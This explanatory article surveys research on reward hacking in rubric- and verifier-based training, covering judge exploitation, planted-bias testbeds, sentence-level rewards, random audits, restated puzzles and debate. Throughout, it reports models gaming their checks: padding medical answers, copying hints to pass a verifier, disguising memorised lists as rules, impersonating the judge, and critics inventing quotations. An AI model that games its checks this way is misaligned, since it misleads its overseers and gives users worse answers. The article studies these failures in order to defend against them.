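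第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the medallists' view that solving problems is a tool and a proxy for the real goal of conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution usually meant that someone had found a new idea or method. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified it, sometimes for decades, until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that rapidly producing true-or-false verdicts will destroy the conditions in which ideas grow. They also complain that some AI solutions come out too hurriedly for anyone to identify the new ideas or credit earlier work.

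Solving a hard problem and understanding it used to come from the same work. Mathematicians could reward solutions and get understanding as well, because people had no easier way to reach a solution. AI may have separated the two. If so, understanding could decline even if every proof is correct and nobody fakes anything.

The strongest reply comes from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that ideas of what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, have always changed. Mathematicians came to accept symbolic calculation and later computer-assisted proofs. They also accepted the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof took decades and filled thousands of pages, more than any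 individual could fully absorb. An AI's proof may take many people to interpret, as some human proofs do.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a proof is worthless unless one person can understand it. A reliable check could even help readers understand a proof, because once they know it is correct, they can spend their time looking for its ideas. Experts needed months just to verify Wiles's proof.

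But Nguyen shows only that a community can come to understand such proofs, while the medallists doubt that it will have the time or incentive. Human proofs on the scale of the classification were rare, and the people who wrote them could explain parts to others. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in one day, and according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Interpreting one manuscript could easily take a specialist weeks.

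Formalisation itself could also do damage. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large, coordinated effort but warn that a rushed one would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting harm.

OpenAI has promised to write clearer exposition and provide better citations in future releases, and to fund workshops on understanding major AI results. It published ten summaries of the model's reasoning with its October manuscripts.

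## Does a longer or better-applied checklist stop the gaming?

No program can check medical advice the way Lean checks a proof, so developers often rely on a rubric and a model judge. If the trained model games the rubric, the obvious remedies are a judge that applies the criteria more accurately and a rubric with more criteria.

### From a checklist to a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe an early version of the method. For each question, a strong model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a mistake to avoid), and the label sets the weight. The model in training then writes 16 answers, and a judge marks each answer yes or no on every criterion. Each answer's reward is again the share of the total weight it earns.

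One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to give only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm.

Imagine two answers. One works through the formula and prescribes all 780 units. The other is two sentences long, prescribes 150 units and explains why. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training, the rubric treats them like this:

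| Criterion | Weight | 780 units | 150 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then the safer dose | 0.7 | Half | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Explains what the base deficit means | 0.3 | Yes | No |
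| Warns about correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | Yes |

A strict judge rejects the half-met criterion, so the risky answer scores 2.0/5.3, or 0.38, and the safe one 2.6/5.3, or 0.49. A lenient judge accepts it, and the risky answer wins with 0.51. A better judge would fix this verifier error, but points for arithmetic would still make up for a bad dose, which is why even the strict judge gives the risky answer more than three-quarters of the safe answer's reward.

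### What a weak judge lets through

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, measured the two problems separately. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model four times, once with a weak judge and once with a strong judge on each of two sets of questions, medical and science. The rubrics and training settings were otherwise the same. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the results but did not influence training. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 per cent of both.

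Their main measure is the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is

(weight of new credits that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all new credits)

Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. All three panel members reject the first, two reject the second, and none rejects the third. The exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50 per cent. The second criterion doesn't count as exploited, although most of the panel rejected it, so the measure probably understates the problem.

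With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science. The weak judge's medical result was similar for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to the smallest model.

A rising exploitation rate doesn't by itself show that the judge is making more mistakes. If 60 new credits are sound and 40 are false, the rate is 40 per cent. If the model later starts running out of real improvements and gains only 20 sound credits, the rate rises to 67 per cent even though the number of false credits is still 40. Some false credits may also come and go at random from one checkpoint to the next.

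But random errors would not keep raising the total reward, and with the weak judge the reward kept rising while the panel's score stalled. The model did learn something from training with the weak judge at first. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 but had slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

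Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly awarded credits by cause. In 36 per cent, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35 per cent, the judge credited something the answer only implied. In the remaining 29 per cent, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The model therefore seems to have written more and more answers of the kind that judges misread anyway, rather than finding one special trick.

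Splitting each compound criterion into its parts would remove some of these errors, but an answer would then receive points for whichever parts it meets, which may be the easy ones.

### A warning sign without a panel

Running three leading models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper sign that training had stopped helping. Their measure, the self-internalization gap, compares how the model writes when it can see the rubric with how it writes when it can't.

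At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric into the model's instructions and had it write ten answers to each question. They then calculated the average log-probability per token that the model assigned to those answers with the rubric and without it. The gap is the average without the rubric minus the average with it. For example, if the average is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.4. A gap near zero means the model writes much the same answer whether or not it sees the rubric.

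The gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's reward was still at or near its highest point when training ended, so it could not be used to detect that peak.

This makes the gap a useful signal for when to stop training, but it can't reveal problems that the rubric leaves out. A model that has fully absorbed a bad checklist will have a small gap. With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of the medical run, even though overall quality fell during that run.

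### Planting a bias on purpose

An ordinary judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting known biases in a testbed called CHERRL. One judge scored each answer by the rubric. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself or a certain layout.

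They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two kinds of task with each of the four biases. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bias, and its total reward rose while its rubric score stalled or fell. In the other two, the feature may have been so rare that the model never found it. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. Training with a bonus for particular words raised it only to 44.4, and with a bonus for blessings only to 43.2. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

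These runs differ from the clean one only in the bonus, so they are better evidence of cause than the comparison of weak and strong judges, which differ from each other in many ways. The bonus was large, though, and a real judge's biases may be weaker or less consistent.

The gaming began between steps 68 and 478. It tended to begin earlier when the feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. For example, a blessing at the end of sound medical advice earns reward along with the advice. This pattern comes from six runs, but it suggests that the most dangerous biases are those that favour something good answers often contain, and these may also be the hardest to notice.

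An AI agent with access only to the training logs located the start of the gaming to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors, which looked at a fixed sample of steps, missed it in three of the six runs.

CHERRL tests only verifier error. Its measure of true quality is another rubric score, so it can't show what happens to qualities that the rubric leaves out.

### Higher scores and worse answers

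To study those qualities, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge to those of the untrained model on 500 questions. The same three panel models judged each pair of answers twice, with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8 per cent of questions when they had the rubric, but the untrained model's on 78.4 per cent when they didn't.

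The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91 (from 5.71 to 2.80). Safety hardly changed, and the overall rating fell by 1.02 points.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics are a likely cause. They sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to look for. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, had 90.2 per cent of the weight, while criteria about avoiding something, such as a false statement, had 8.6 per cent. Someone writing a rubric can list the facts a good answer should contain, but can't list every way an answer might be wrong, bloated or beside the point. Adding material is therefore usually worth the risk for the model.

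The trained model behaved as this account predicts. It met 42.5 per cent of the criteria on what to include, up from 27.6 per cent, but slightly fewer of the criteria on what to avoid than before. It improved most on the criteria for safety disclaimers, meeting 60 per cent of them, up from 26 per cent. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The ratings for factual correctness may have fallen partly because the answers were longer. The judges' instructions tied this rating to the number of false claims, with 5 points for one or two and 3 points for three or four. An answer with one false claim in 12 would therefore get a higher rating than one with three in 36, though the error rate is the same. Mahmoud and colleagues found that as the model met more criteria on a question, its answers contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. Even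 at the same error rate, a patient who reads three false claims is worse off than one who reads a single false claim.

The judge mattered here too. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one. Better verdicts thus more than halved the drop in both fields, even though the rubrics were equally lopsided.

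Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the two models' answers on HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5 per cent of their weight to things an answer should avoid. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, which they consider consistent with the more balanced rubrics, but those can't be the reason because the model never trained on them. A more likely reason is that its answers grew less on HealthBench, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

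The researchers describe the link between the rubrics' balance and the decline as a correlation, and they trained only once in each setting. They made the comparison with and without the rubric only on the 7-billion-parameter model. The judges were models. Their verdicts on single criteria agreed fairly well with those of human experts, but nobody checked their overall preferences against experts' preferences.

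### Adding criteria or changing how they count

If too few criteria penalise bad material, adding some should help. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Eat Your Precision* with the same starting model and collection of medical rubrics. In one run, they added two general criteria to every rubric, requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. In another, they gave more weight to the existing criteria on what to avoid. They also tested a rubric that gained new criteria during training.

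Their own method, FORK, leaves the rubric alone and examines the answer sentence by sentence. A sentence counts only if it is correct and helps to meet a criterion that other sentences haven't already covered. Precision (P) is the share of sentences that count, and recall (R) is the ordinary rubric score. The reward in the basic version is

2PR / (P + R)

Suppose an answer has 20 sentences, 8 of which count, and its rubric score is 0.6. Its reward is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 1.0, or 0.48. The model then adds 20 sentences, 2 of which count, and the rubric score rises to 0.7. The ordinary reward would also rise, but this one falls to 0.37 because precision drops from 0.4 to 0.25.

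GPT-5.4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the untrained model, without using the rubric:

| Reward in training | Preferred to the untrained model | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rubric | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| More weight on avoiding things | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| New criteria added during training | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| General criteria applied to each sentence | 44.0% | 4,312 |
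| FORK | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The second and fifth rows are the most informative, because both rewards check whether the answer is necessary and correct. Adding these criteria to the checklist as two extra items did almost nothing, but applying them to each sentence and using the formula to combine the result with the rubric score made a large difference. One reason may be that a single verdict on the whole answer can't distinguish one useless sentence from fifty, so an answer that has already failed gets no further penalty for being longer. Two items also have little effect on the score when a rubric has many others.

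FORK's obvious weakness is that it uses the rubric to determine whether a sentence is necessary, so a vital warning that the rubric's author forgot would lower the answer's score. Under the standard reward, the warning would have no effect. This doesn't seem to have caused much harm in the experiment, where GPT-5.4 rated FORK's answers as safer than those from the standard rubric. But GPT-5.4's instructions also covered conciseness and correctness, which FORK rewards, so the 68 per cent may overstate the method's benefit.

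*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead attributes the problem to scoring each criterion separately and adding up the scores. In the bicarbonate example, points for arithmetic made up for a risky dose. The study measured how much reward such substitutions earn by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

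The study then trained a 4-billion-parameter model three times with each of several methods for combining the same criteria. Coverage is the HealthBench rubric score. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Reward in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
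| Criteria added up separately | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| The same, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

With the lower limit, answers were 42 per cent shorter but barely more appropriate, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. When told "My baby has a fever", the model trained in the standard way wrote over 10,000 characters and still failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. A shorter answer can fail in the same way if it is mostly easy points.

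Grouping the criteria or scoring them together, with their wording unchanged, recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss. Scoring each criterion separately and adding up the scores is therefore at most part of the cause. In science, the same two changes recovered little, and the researchers had to rewrite the criteria as well as group them.

The two studies point to different main causes, but in both, the largest improvements came from changing how criteria count towards the reward. Adding criteria or adjusting their weights made little difference in either study. Another proposal, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), also leaves the list unchanged and scores outputs on a random selection of the criteria.

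### When rubric training does improve the whole answer

The decline isn't universal. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained models on writing tasks, adding up the criteria in the standard way, and appropriateness rose by 16 points. Two judges that weren't given the rubric preferred the trained model's output in nearly every pair. The study doesn't establish why, but suggests that a model may work new material into a piece of writing instead of adding it at the end.

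In the same comparison, the two judges that didn't use a rubric disagreed sharply on science. One preferred the untrained model in 1 per cent of pairs and the other in 90 per cent, so conclusions about overall quality in science can depend on the choice of judge. The medical result is firmer, because both of these judges and all three used by Mahmoud and colleagues tended to prefer the untrained model.

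Rubric training doesn't always lengthen answers. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model trained on expert-written criteria for following instructions raised its rubric score from 0.756 to 0.795 while its answers became a third shorter. The experiment didn't measure overall quality.

Some evidence also supports broader rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues found that a model trained only on the essential criteria scored 34.9 per cent on HealthBench, while one trained on the full list scored 37.2 per cent. Leaving out the pitfalls made no difference, perhaps because the model that wrote the criteria was bad at predicting which mistakes would matter. But HealthBench is also a rubric, so a higher score there doesn't rule out the kind of decline Mahmoud and colleagues found.

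The best evidence of an overall improvement comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), because people judged the results. The study trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans. Each rubric had ten criteria drawn from a published paper. The judge credited a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as giving specific details, justifying the approach and keeping costs down. Plans over 750 words lost reward.

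Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans for 100 research goals, with three experts on each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70 per cent of comparisons, and its average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. In tests on a smaller model, removing either the specific criteria or the general guidelines made the results much worse, at least according to another model using the same rubrics.

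This check was broader than the ordinary rubric, but it also differed in other ways. The general guidelines applied to every criterion, so a plan couldn't make up for breaking them by mentioning one more topic. The word limit kept the model from padding its plans. Goel and colleagues also used a version of the model from early in training, because a stronger judge's scores later stopped rising along with the training judge's.

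Even so, some qualities got worse. The experts found the trained model's plan more feasible in only 36 per cent of comparisons and clearer to carry out in 44 per cent. The checklist did address feasibility, since one of its seven guidelines covered cost and effort. But the training judge, a copy of the untrained model, couldn't apply that guideline properly. It rated the plans as improving in this respect, while the stronger judge rated them as getting worse.

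## How should a limited amount of checking be spent?

Developers can't check every quality of every output. They have to use some of their checks to find out whether gaming has moved to qualities that training doesn't check, because the checks used in training can't detect this.

### What the training record can't reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for a fixed verifier that gives every answer a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose a set of tests accepts a thousand programs. All of them might be right, or 300 might fail on untested inputs. The tests return the same thousand passes in both cases, so the model gets the same updates, and the training record contains the same answers, rewards and gradients. An alarm calculated from that record will therefore go off in both cases or in neither.

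Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't help much, because the record doesn't show which ones. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing right ones.

The proof covers only monitors that know nothing about the task beyond the verifier's verdicts, so other monitors could still work. A programmer who opens an accepted program and finds a list of memorised outputs, for example, is using knowledge that the verdicts don't contain. The exploitation rate also uses outside information, because it relies on stronger judges, whereas the self-internalization gap depends only on the model and its rubric.

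The simplest source of outside information is a thorough check of a small random sample. If 5 per cent of accepted answers are wrong, a sample of 60 will include at least one wrong answer about 95 per cent of the time. Detecting relocation takes more checking, because the developer has to compare two rates. The developer would need to check about 430 answers from before the change and 430 from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent.

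Moya and colleagues also used such audits to correct training. A small model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits but errors before them, so the model could pass by copying it. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers to test problems, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. In other runs, audits checked whether accepted answers were entirely correct, and training made the errors they found less likely. The model then answered 97.2 per cent of problems correctly when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2 per cent when a random quarter were.

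Auditing a quarter was probably enough because the model had one main trick, so catching that trick on one problem also made the model less likely to use it on others. A model with many rare tricks would need more audits. The audits were also free of errors, which is easy to achieve for digits but hard for medical advice. The method guarantees nothing about kinds of answers that have no chance of being audited.

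### Restating the problem

A developer can catch some gaming by restating a problem and checking whether the old solution still works. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) call their version isomorphic perturbation testing in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. They gave models logic puzzles about trains. In a simple example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The model should find a rule that explains this, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". But an ordinary verifier tests only whether the answer gives each train the right direction, so "train0 goes east, train1 goes west" also passes.

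To tell these answers apart, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars without changing their colours or other features, then apply the same answer to the renamed puzzle. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because there is no longer a train0. Renaming also exposes disguised lists. GPT-5 once produced what looked like a rule, that a train goes east if it has any one of several cars, but the rule identified each car by name.

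These are some of the results on 1,000 puzzles:

| Model | Shortcuts | Hardest 250 puzzles solved properly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 368 | 3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0 | 2% |

Helff and colleagues suggest that extra computation may go into finding shortcuts instead of reasoning better. With more computation, GPT-5 Mini seems to have done both, since it also solved far more of the hard puzzles properly. They found no shortcuts in models that, as far as they know, had no training on verifiable rewards. But two of the three OLMo models with such training took no shortcuts either, so the training doesn't always produce shortcuts.

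Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the verifier. With the ordinary verifier, scores on original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250, then separated, ending about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. When the verifier used renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero.

This check takes very little effort, because a program can do the renaming and a solver that takes no shortcuts has no extra work. But it blocks only shortcuts that depend on names. Suppose every eastbound train in a puzzle happens to have three cars. A rule based on that coincidence would still pass after any renaming, and the developer would need new trains to expose it.

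A developer can also look for weaknesses in the verifier before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier to find wrong answers that it accepts. For example, some verifiers treat whatever a program prints as evidence that the program is correct.

### Checking at random

Suppose an output has five quality dimensions and the developer can check only one each time. If the developer always checks the same one, a producer can fake the other four without being caught. If the developer instead picks one at random after the work is finished, each dimension has a one-in-five chance of being checked.

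If faking one dimension saves the producer 4 units of effort and is caught a fifth of the time, faking is worthwhile unless the penalty for getting caught is more than 4 ÷ 1/5, or 20 units. Faking two dimensions saves 8 units but doubles the chance of getting caught, so the required penalty stays at 20. If the verifier misses half the fakes it examines, the required penalty rises to 40.

A tax office can impose a fine larger than the tax somebody evaded, but training rewards often don't allow a penalty larger than the reward. The verifier that Moya and colleagues analyse gives only 1 or 0, and the standard rubric reward, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* defines it, can't go below 0 or above 1. A producer that gets caught can therefore lose at most the whole reward. If approval is worth 10 units of effort, it loses at most 10, which is too little to deter faking here unless the developer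 checks more than two of the five dimensions each time.

In training, a model may fake because fakes pass more often, rather than because they save effort. Suppose honest attempts pass 60 per cent of the time and fakes pass 80 per cent of the time, failing only when the randomly chosen check covers the faked dimension. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, training favours faking. If a caught fake scores −1 and an honest failure still scores 0, both strategies average 0.6, and any harsher penalty favours honest work. But the verifier then has to distinguish fakes from honest failures, which is often hard.

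The training algorithm can also cancel out a large penalty. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which a large penalty also increases. If one of eight attempts is a caught fake and the other seven earn the full reward, the caught fake gets a push of −2.65 whether it scored 0, −1 or −100, and the others get +0.38 each. If the other seven are fakes that escaped, all eight pushes fall on fakes and add up to zero, so training doesn't discourage faking in general. Random checks therefore work best while the model still makes enough honest attempts for comparison.

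Randomly choosing which listed dimension to check makes faking any of them riskier, with only one check. It does nothing about qualities that nobody listed. If a shared budget or target links those qualities to the listed ones, gaming can still shift to the unlisted ones.

### Changing the rubric at every step

*Rubric Dropout* describes a similar method for rubrics. At each training step, it removes a random share of the criteria, usually 30 or 50 per cent, and scores all 16 attempts at a question on the remaining ones. The study trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge scored their answers to a separate set of questions. For the largest model, the stronger judge's scores were:

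| Training | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, half removed at each step | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, half removed at each step | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The method made little difference to the best score, and it reduced but didn't prevent the decline that followed. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points when the rubric stayed the same. Removing 60 per cent of the criteria, which the study tried only in medicine, was slightly worse than removing none.

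Removing criteria doesn't penalize fakes on average the way a fine would, because a fake that satisfies one criterion earns credit whenever that criterion is in use, just as honest work does. *Rubric Dropout* suggests that the method works by adding noise. An answer that beats the rest on only one criterion gets an erratic reward, while one that is better on many criteria gets a steadier reward. The paper presents this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

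The method is weaker when criteria overlap. One medical rubric had three criteria about the age at which a childhood elbow injury becomes rare. If each has an even chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight; otherwise, a stock sentence on the subject still earns credit. Removing similar criteria as a group raised the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

The judge still marks every criterion, so the method neither adds nor saves judge calls. Nearly all the results come from single training runs. As in the CHERRL experiments, the measure of quality was another rubric score, so it can miss the same qualities.

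### Adding criteria during training

Part of the budget can also go to writing new criteria during training. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) did this for a model that searches the web and writes reports with citations. Before training, a second model ran searches on each question and wrote some permanent criteria. During training, it read the first model's latest answers and added more. Some of the added criteria rewarded useful facts in those answers, and others penalised bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look more precise.

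To keep the list short, Shao and colleagues removed any added criterion on which all the current answers scored the same, and kept those on which scores differed most. *RARE* (2026) shows why a fixed list becomes less useful. As training continued, all eight attempts earned full credit on more and more of the original criteria, so those criteria could no longer train the model to favor one answer over another.

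The DR Tulu model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6 during this training, but that doesn't show how much the new criteria contributed. *RARE* has a cleaner comparison between two copies of a model trained from the same point for 20 more steps, one with the original rubric and one with a revised version. The revised rubric gave better results. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reports gains of up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone.

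New criteria make faking harder only where the rubric writer notices it. A criterion against a visible sign of gaming may also remove the sign without stopping the gaming. A trick can also become too common to correct. If every answer to a question includes the same invented statistic, they all fail a criterion against it, so the criterion has no effect on training and the system removes that criterion.

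The method is also expensive, because a capable model has to keep reading new answers. Shao and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for this. In *EvoRubric* (2026), the model in training writes the new criteria as well as the answers. This avoids the need for a separate rubric writer, but it gives the model some control over its own checks. To limit this control, the model also receives feedback on whether its criteria are valid.

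### Letting the producer choose

A verifier who can make only one check can also ask the producer what to check. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study a listener who must accept or reject a request and can verify only one of the two facts it depends on. The speaker knows both facts and always wants the listener to accept. The listener can punish a lie only by rejecting the request, as with a reward of 1 or 0.

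In one of their examples, an employer wants to hire an applicant who did well enough on average in two earlier jobs, but has time to interview only one of the former employers. Suppose performance in each job is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the employer wants the two performances to total at least 1.

| Rule | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Always check the first job, and hire if the score was at least 1/2 | 1 in 4 |
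| Ask for both scores, check one at random, and hire if the applicant told the truth about it | 1 in 4 |
| Let the applicant pick the job, and hire if the score was at least 2/3 | 1 in 6 |

The random check does badly because an unqualified applicant can lie about one job and tell the truth about the other. Half of the unqualified applicants get through this way. Under the last rule, failing to name a job suggests that an applicant is unqualified, because only one in eight of those who can't show a score of 2/3 in either job is qualified. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule with a single check makes fewer mistakes in this example.

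Random checks do better in some other cases. Suppose an applicant has had three jobs, each either good or bad, and the employer wants at least two good ones. There are eight possible records, and the best non-random rule gets two of them wrong. If the applicant instead names two good jobs and the employer checks one of them at random, only applicants with exactly one good job can cheat successfully. Three records fit that description, and each gets through half the time, so the employer makes 1.5 mistakes on average.

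Their main result is that, with two facts and a finite number of possible cases, at least one of the best rules is always very simple. The listener hears the speaker's claim and then either rejects it or checks one fact, using at most a fair coin toss to decide. With such a rule, the chance of a mistake never has to exceed one in three.

Some mistakes are unavoidable, though. Imagine one applicant who did well in both jobs, one who did well only in the first, and one who did well only in the second. The employer wants only the applicant who did well in both, but all three can claim to have done so. If the employer checks the first job, the applicant who did well only in that job gets through, and the same is true of the second. If the employer turns everyone away, the good applicant is wrongly rejected. Under any rule, the three applicants' chances of being wrongly judged add up to at least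 1.

The applicants can't change how they did in their old jobs, but a model in training can adapt to the rule. If a developer accepts any output that is excellent in one respect, the model may learn to excel in that respect and neglect everything else. Letting the producer choose therefore makes more sense for selecting among finished outputs than for training.

### Letting an opponent choose

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue against each other in front of a human judge, who decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each agent has a reason to point to the weakest part of its opponent's work.

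One example is counting primes. Suppose a model claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. It must then give a figure for each half of the range. If these add up to 170, at least one is wrong, and the opponent picks a half with a wrong figure. The model splits that half in the same way, and after about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime.

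The judge ignores nearly all the numbers, but the model can't safely fake any of them. A good opponent can make faking riskier on any quality the judge cares about, even one nobody thought to list. In the example with five dimensions, the penalty needed to deter a fake falls from 20 to 5 when an opponent exposes fakes 80 per cent of the time.

All this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They tested it with pictures of handwritten digits. A judge shown six random pixels from the bright part of a picture named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns revealing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a wrong digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9 per cent of the time. This fell to 74.4 per cent when the liar didn't have to commit. The players couldn't lie about the pixels, whereas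 a critic of an essay can misquote it.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested the idea by training a model on maths problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge worked alone, the model learned to fool it, so the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of the model's answers included text that impersonated the judge or a critic.

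In other runs, the same model also played a critic, which was rewarded more when the judge rejected the solution. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and accuracy held up. At its best, the model got 74.7 per cent of problems right, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent when an answer key replaced the judge. The improvement at the peak was small, but avoiding the later decline matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

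The critic can game the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words largely fixed this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable, though the solver's replies relied on capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues also summarise a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy improved but the critic misled the judge with false objections.

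*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was both better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and had its objections treated by the judge as claims to verify. A judge can therefore use a critic's objections to decide what to check, but still has to do the checking.

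Debate also makes training take more compute. Kenton and colleagues had to use a lower learning rate to keep it stable, and about half of each batch went to training the critic. Their judge assessed only whether the final answer was right, so training didn't reward the critic for objecting to a bad derivation that led to a right answer. The experiment shows that an opponent can reduce verifier error on one dimension, but doesn't test whether an opponent would find the qualities that a model has neglected.
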